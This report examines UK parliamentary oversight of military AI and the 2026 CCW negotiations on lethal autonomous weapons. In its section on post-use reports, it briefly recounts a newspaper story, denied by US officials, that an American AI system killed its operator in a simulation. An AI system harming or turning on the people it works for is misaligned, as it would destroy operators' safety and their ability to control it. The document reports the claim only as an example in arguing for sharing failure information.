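The Lords committee asked the government to give select committees, the cross-party groups that examine its work, enough time and information to scrutinise its AI policy. The committee accepted that some of the information would be sensitive, but said there were established ways of handling this and that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability".

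The ministry agreed in principle. It had given the inquiry closed briefings, and it promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms". Lord Lisvane complained in the April debate that the government had made no apparent effort to show how accountability would work. He was right, because a committee cannot tell what it has missed if the ministry decides what is suitable. The existing channels would be sufficient only if somebody outside the ministry could insist on seeing a particular document, and the ministry offered no such right in its reply.

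With that right, members could learn more from closed access than from any other form of scrutiny. They could read a weapons review, ask the lawyers who wrote it how they had dealt with civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, and check whether the tests supported the answer. They couldn't tell the public what they had read, so voters would still have to take their word for it, but the group would include the government's opponents.

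The members would also need to understand what they read. Drone Wars UK observed that some of the Lords committee's members "appeared to have difficulty" with the technical concepts, even though the committee had two specialist advisers. The committee was also temporary. Lord Mitchell had pushed for a formal mechanism to keep its report up to date, and told the House that the government had "totally ignored this request".

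### What the ministry itself knows

Parliament cannot get information from a ministry that does not have it. The committee heard widespread concern about defence procurement, including about a lack of expertise in software and data. It also found that the ministry was offering AI specialists around half of what private companies paid. When a weapon contains another company's software, the training data may not be available to inspect.

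The committee therefore wanted enough qualified staff, attracted by new pay scales or seconded from industry, to subject developers' offers to "demanding scrutiny". It also proposed an independent committee of experienced executives to overhaul the buying of military AI. Its members would advise on how to set clear criteria for each system before buying it and check the system against them after deployment, with regular independent audits.

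The ministry conceded that it might not be able to match private pay and promised more flexible allowances and more staff exchanges with industry. It described a new commercial unit meant to buy technology faster, and said it would consider bringing in outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body". It did not respond to the proposal for regular audits. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* argues that the ministry supported the recommendations that matched its own plans, including better procurement, and the ministry's response on buying faster fits that description well.

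The most useful offer in the reply is that the ministry would examine options for making suppliers disclose their models, the data behind them and how they trained them. This does not commit the ministry to requiring disclosure. If the contract does not require it, military lawyers may be unable to get the information later, and then could not pass it on to a select committee.

The ministry conceded most on its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, the group of outside experts and officials on which Moyes served. The committee had asked for the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, and for an annual transparency report. By April 2024 the ministry had published the terms, the membership and the minutes of all six meetings held since 2021. Drone Wars UK said it had long called for such measures. The ministry's answer on the annual report was again that it was considering options.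 The published minutes are a real gain because they let outsiders see what advice the ministry received. However, the panel cannot stop a purchase, and its chair is the ministry's second most senior civil servant.

### Should Parliament vote?

Neither the campaigners nor the Lords committee asked for a vote on each purchase, although Lisvane said that Parliament "must be at the centre of decision-making" on developing and using the weapons. In Britain, arguments about parliamentary votes have mostly concerned military action. *The UK's Use of Armed Drones* (2018), a report by the APPG on Drones, an informal cross-party group, distinguished operations that Parliament had authorised from those it had not, and examined the drone strike that killed Reyaad Khan and Ruhul Amin. In PoliticsHome's *Britain's armed drone policy is failing to keep up*, supporters of tighter rules on drones asked for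 "proper avenues for Parliamentary scrutiny" and warned against excluding Parliament from "the big questions of war".

There is a precedent for a vote on a weapon, since the Commons voted in 2016 to renew the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. A vote would make ministers argue for the purchase in public, and it could stop them. But approving a purchase may do little to control how the weapon is later used. Burt pointed out that some weapons now need an operator to approve each attack, but that a technical upgrade could remove this requirement. The ministry came close to making the same point when it argued against adopting a definition. It worried that a ban might cover systems which it prevented from acting autonomously, "because of underlying system potential". Parliament could therefore approve a drone that needs an officer's consent to strike, and the armed forces could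 remove that requirement years later without buying anything. If Parliament votes at all, it would be better to vote before the armed forces first use a weapon in autonomous mode.

The objection about speed is also strongest here. The Earl of Erroll told the Lords that parliamentary scrutiny would be too slow because "we are no good at scrutinising at high speed". He was probably right about votes. In a war where each side changes its drones every few weeks, a vote on each change would be absurd. But reporting annual figures would not delay anything, nor would a confidential look at a weapons review while the factory is already working. In an emergency, the ministry could buy first and inform a committee afterwards. Erroll himself said "we need scrutiny", provided that it was not overbearing. British procurement has also been slow without votes on autonomous weapons, and Hamilton said it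 had been lacking "even in the days when I was responsible for some of it".

### Reports after use

The committee concluded that testing an autonomous weapon against every situation it might meet "may be impossible". Sharkey had told the committee that nobody can know from simulations how such a weapon will behave on a battlefield, particularly against other military systems. Some faults will therefore appear only in use, after any vote or review, which is the strongest reason for wanting reports afterwards.

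The ministry already lists "after action" reports and investigations among its controls, but it did not offer to send them to Parliament. The committee's proposed audits would have partly overlapped with these, but it did not specifically request a report to Parliament on each use. Hamilton, who does not favour regulation, made a good argument for sharing such information. Newspapers had reported that an American AI system had killed its operator in a simulation. When the committee asked about it, the Americans replied that it had never happened. "That might be true—who knows?" Hamilton said. He contrasted this with airlines, which share information about what goes wrong and are safer as a result.

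Stevens wanted officials to have considerable latitude to try new ways of buying, without "post-hoc 'Gotcha' censure" from Parliament. If every failed trial leads to a hostile hearing, officials will avoid trials, and the armed forces will discover the faults in combat. Parliament could reduce this risk by treating failed experiments differently from strikes that hit the wrong people. Reports on strikes may contain little more than the weapon's own sensor data if nobody visits the site or speaks to survivors.

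The US Congress has gone further than Westminster here. Its defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 added periodic reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements resemble committee access combined with reports after the event, and they do not require Congress to vote on each weapon. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in March 2024, but its resolutions are not binding.

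### Parliament since the inquiry

The ministry had promised to publish detailed internal rules, called *Dependable AI in Defence*, in early 2024, and it published the first part that November. Drone Wars UK and other groups had long asked for such guidance. Outsiders can now compare the ministry's conduct, where they can see it, with its written procedures.

Much of Parliament's attention has moved towards getting AI into military service. The Commons Defence Committee's 2025 report on the subject opens with the "decisive advantage" AI could give in a conflict. Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield* summarised a parliamentary report as a warning that Britain was not moving fast enough. In September 2025 Clement-Jones co-chaired a meeting on AI-enabled weapons, recorded in the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *AI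 in Military and Defence* (2026). The meeting covered ethical and legal questions as well as military benefits, but all-party groups are informal and cannot compel a minister to attend.

Baroness Helic, a Conservative, raised the subject again in a Lords debate on 5 June 2026. Craig Langford reported in the UK Defence Journal that she asked ministers whether they would keep lethal force under meaningful human control, and whether they backed international attempts to restrict or ban fully autonomous weapons. She also asked who would be accountable if such a weapon failed and killed civilians. Her questions were closer to the campaigners' than to the Lords committee's, and none was about what the ministry is buying.

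The UK government's Defence Investment Plan, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, bases the Army's new way of fighting on "the widespread adoption of autonomous systems and AI". One project is a targeting web. According to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the government's Strategic Defence Review, told the Defence Committee that the web would combine data from satellites, drones, phones and other sources to support decisions, "including ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems", under human supervision. If a person approves each target, the web is not an autonomous weapon, however much the software has shaped the choice, so a duty to report only autonomous weapons to Parliament would not cover it.

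## Have the campaigns changed what governments do?

Campaigners have put most of their effort into getting a treaty, which would limit what Britain may buy and use even if the Ministry of Defence never showed Parliament a weapons review. Most governments now say they want negotiations, but the United States and Russia do not. The UN Secretary-General wanted a treaty finished by 2026, and that year is nearly over.

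### From Geneva to New York

At their five-yearly review conference in December 2021, after seven years of talks, the CCW's members considered whether to start negotiating rules. Many countries wanted a ban, but *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that several others opposed one, including the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel. Since the CCW works by consensus, their opposition was enough to block a ban.

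In theory, consensus gives every state the same veto, but the veto is much more useful to a state that wants no new rules. Such a state gets what it wants by blocking a text, because the law stays as it is, while a treaty supporter that blocks a weak text also ends up with no new rules.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and all 193 UN members can vote. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it can commission reports, open treaty negotiations and adopt the resulting text. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference run by consensus. Within days, the treaty's supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it with only those three states voting against. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and states that lose a vote have little reason to join.

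The campaigners turned to the UN General Assembly in 2023. That October the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to agree a treaty by 2026. In December the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution requested little more than a report from Guterres on governments' views, and even the United States voted for it. The next year's resolution urged the CCW's experts to keep their promise to finish their work early, preferably by the end of 2025. Stop Killer Robots reported that 161 states had supported it, and called progress in the CCW "a tall order", as its members could not even agree on their rules of procedure.

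So the campaigners have used the Assembly mostly to put pressure on the CCW. The Assembly has not opened negotiations of its own.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts had been working since 2024 on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording allowed the group to draft rules without deciding whether they would become law. The Dutch chair produced successive drafts. In March 2026 the aim was still a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations later (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, 2026). Italy's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the experts had reached consensus on the night of 4 September.

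Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down". Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarised the elements. Their description of an autonomous weapon excludes attacks whose planner decides the specific target and timing, which is close to the test the ICRC proposed in 2021. The elements call for states to keep the weapons under responsible human command and control, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine. States should appropriately limit the scale, target types, duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's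 output too readily.

The final text includes most of the ICRC's proposed limits in some form, but neither of its proposed bans. The August draft had included the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC complained that this ban had been left out despite broad support, and that the experts had done little more than reaffirm general principles of the law of war. Governments have therefore accepted the part of the proposal that most resembles what careful armed forces say they already do.

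### Three plans for the November conference

The Seventh Review Conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, had to decide what to do with these elements. Magnus Løvold's reports on the preparations, in the newsletter Spoiler Alert, are detailed but not neutral. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva that criticises the treaty's opponents, publishes the newsletter.

*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a protocol, a binding addition to the CCW, within a year. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then drafted a proposal allowing two years. He was acting as incoming chair of the committee handling the subject, so his draft was more an attempt at compromise than a statement of Peruvian policy.

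The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. The table compares the three plans with what the conference adopted, using figures from 日本時事新聞.

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven states** | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| **Schialer** | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| **United States** | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
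| **Adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 days a year |

In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) reported Washington's arguments that existing law already covers the weapons, that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. Washington also said that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that states' experience showed autonomy can reduce the risk to civilians.

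The point about speed is reasonable. The point about separate regimes applies to every CCW protocol. By May 2026, for example, 111 of the convention's 128 states had joined the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. But a non-binding instrument avoids this problem only because it binds no state. The claim about civilians may well hold for missile defence at sea, which a treaty of the kind the ICRC wants would not affect, but it applies much less to a drone searching a town.

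### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Diplomats had expected this. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that Russia would probably object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations speak, and that the dispute centred on the European Union's right to do so. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

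A clear majority supported Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording they have not agreed on. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was still holding up the talks on Friday afternoon.

On the last night, the dispute came down to a few words. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Friday's draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then gave way in stages, accepting first a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding elements and no such presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft would still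 have had the experts "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the adopted final document, the experts will draft by consensus an instrument setting out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how to put it into practice. They will also consider whether that law needs codifying and developing. In 2028 they will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the CCW's members will hear a progress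 report that November.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Van Rooijen said that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again asked for a treaty with the two bans it has proposed, though it thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

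The Swiss view has some merit. The previous mandate was for elements of an instrument, and this one is for the instrument itself, with a protocol explicitly under consideration. But the experts must agree on their recommendation by consensus, so any state that objected in November can block it in 2028.

The campaign had set a stricter test beforehand. It wanted a one-year deadline, and it said that a mandate for anything less than a protocol, or with no specified outcome, would be "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). No state rejected the mandate. The ten days of meetings cost little, an estimated $348,700. The delay matters more, because governments that have agreed to two more years in Geneva have a ready excuse not to start negotiating anywhere else.

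### 98, 130 or 163 supporters?

News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave several figures for the number of states in favour, and they measure different things.

On 29 October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China. The quoted words do not specify a binding instrument, so a government could support them and still prefer voluntary guidelines.

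By Stop Killer Robots' own count, 130 states supported a legally binding instrument when the conference opened. The CCW has only 128 members, so the count must include countries with no say in its decisions. The count is also based on what governments have said at various times, and governments can more easily declare support for a treaty than negotiate or ratify one.

The figure of 98 comes from a headline on Stop Killer Robots' website, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and refers to the middle of the conference week. It is the most useful of the three figures for judging what happened in Geneva. If all 98 states were CCW members, they made up about three quarters of the membership. Ziegler reposted a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries had spoken in favour of negotiating a binding ban.

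In the same coverage, Automated Decision Research gave a smaller number, just over 70, for states that considered the experts' elements a good enough basis for negotiations. Brazil had spoken for 42 states on this point in September 2025, so support for starting from an existing text grew quickly within a year.

None of these majorities could decide anything in the CCW. They would matter a lot if the supporters negotiated somewhere else. In that case, 98 or 130 would be a better guide to their number than 163, although some of those governments would probably drop out once they saw the clauses.

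### Has Britain changed its mind?

Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, less than three months after the Earl of Minto, speaking in the Lords, had rejected a swift agreement. The mandate of November 2026 is compatible with everything he said, because the talks stay in the CCW, they are not swift, and nobody has promised new law. Britain accepted the mandate, as every member must for a decision to pass, but it could have done so whether it hoped for a treaty or hoped to avoid one. The final document does not record who objected to what.

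There are some signs that Britain's opposition to regulation has softened. Kahn counted Britain among the opponents in 2021. In September 2026 Lex International named the United States, Russia, India and Israel "amongst the key opponents" and left Britain out. Britain was also not among the five states that voted against the October resolution. This is weak evidence, since Lex International's list was not meant to be complete. Part of the change also comes from the United States, which voted for the first Assembly resolution in 2023 and against the one in October 2026. That makes allies whose positions have not changed look more favourable to regulation than before.

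In 2022, France, Germany and five other European governments proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons. The ICRC and the campaigners want the same two-part structure, but this ban was much narrower and covered weapons that few commanders would want. The draft articles that Britain, the United States and others sponsored in 2023 also combined prohibitions with other measures, all of them based on existing law. Neither proposal came close to banning autonomous weapons that target people.

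Public opinion in Britain, France and Germany favours the campaigners. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons, and support in the other two countries was similarly strong, Løvold reported. Supporting "control" is easy, however, and does not show whether people would give up a weapon that Russia kept.

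British support for making the instrument a binding protocol would be a real departure from the 2024 position. The experts will have to consider whether to make it one by 2028, and until then Britain can take part in the drafting without taking a side.

### How much credit can the campaigners take?

The campaigns' strongest claim is that they helped to put the subject on the agenda and to shape how governments discuss it. When Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for binding rules in November 2026, he asked for bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. These are almost exactly the two bans proposed by the ICRC. The limits in the September elements have the same content, and probably the same origin.

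The campaigns' effect on governments is hard to measure precisely. The talks began a year after the campaign did, but Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, had also called for a moratorium in 2013, and some governments had worries of their own. An army that observes the limits may be continuing its existing practice. Governments can also adopt the campaigners' language without committing themselves to much. In a 2024 submission to the UN, Japan said it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement, but that it wanted effective rules that were not legally binding.

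In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with earlier successful ones against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. They thought it was unlikely to win a binding instrument in the CCW because campaigners had modelled it on the earlier ones without adapting it to a different kind of problem. Landmines can be photographed, and they had already injured people when the campaign against them began. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons that armies already own and value.

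They were right about the CCW, twice if the December 2021 conference counts. It is less clear whether they were right about the reason. The campaign long ago moved away from a simple ban on a class of machine and towards rules on human control, but Russia still blocked the word "negotiate". That suggests that the forum and the military value of the weapons matter more than how campaigners describe the problem.

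The landmine campaign faced a similar obstacle in 1996, when CCW members agreed only to restrict anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and they finished in just over a year, without the United States, Russia or China. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons instead took their proposal back to the CCW in 2026. After it failed, Løvold concluded they would now have to go elsewhere. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute had already urged states to use every mechanism "within and beyond" the CCW.

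The argument for staying in the CCW is that rules without the main military powers would not cover the most important weapons. 日本時事新聞 argued that a protocol would bind Japan but not its neighbours Russia and North Korea, which voted against the October resolution, if they did not join. But a state can take part in CCW negotiations and then decline to ratify the result, so staying there doesn't solve the problem either. A treaty among willing states could still stigmatise the weapons, as Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told the Lords committee about landmines.

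Even that effect can wear off. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it. Dorian Burkhalter of Swissinfo counted these withdrawals among the setbacks for humanitarian disarmament.

Meanwhile, armed forces are going ahead with autonomous weapons. In September 2026, Human Rights Watch referred to growing reports that these weapons were already in use on the battlefield. As Edwards noted, some of the systems in such reports only help a person find targets, so it is uncertain how many fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. The campaigners may have made some governments more cautious about what they say they will build, but there is little sign that the campaigns have slowed the countries that are at war.
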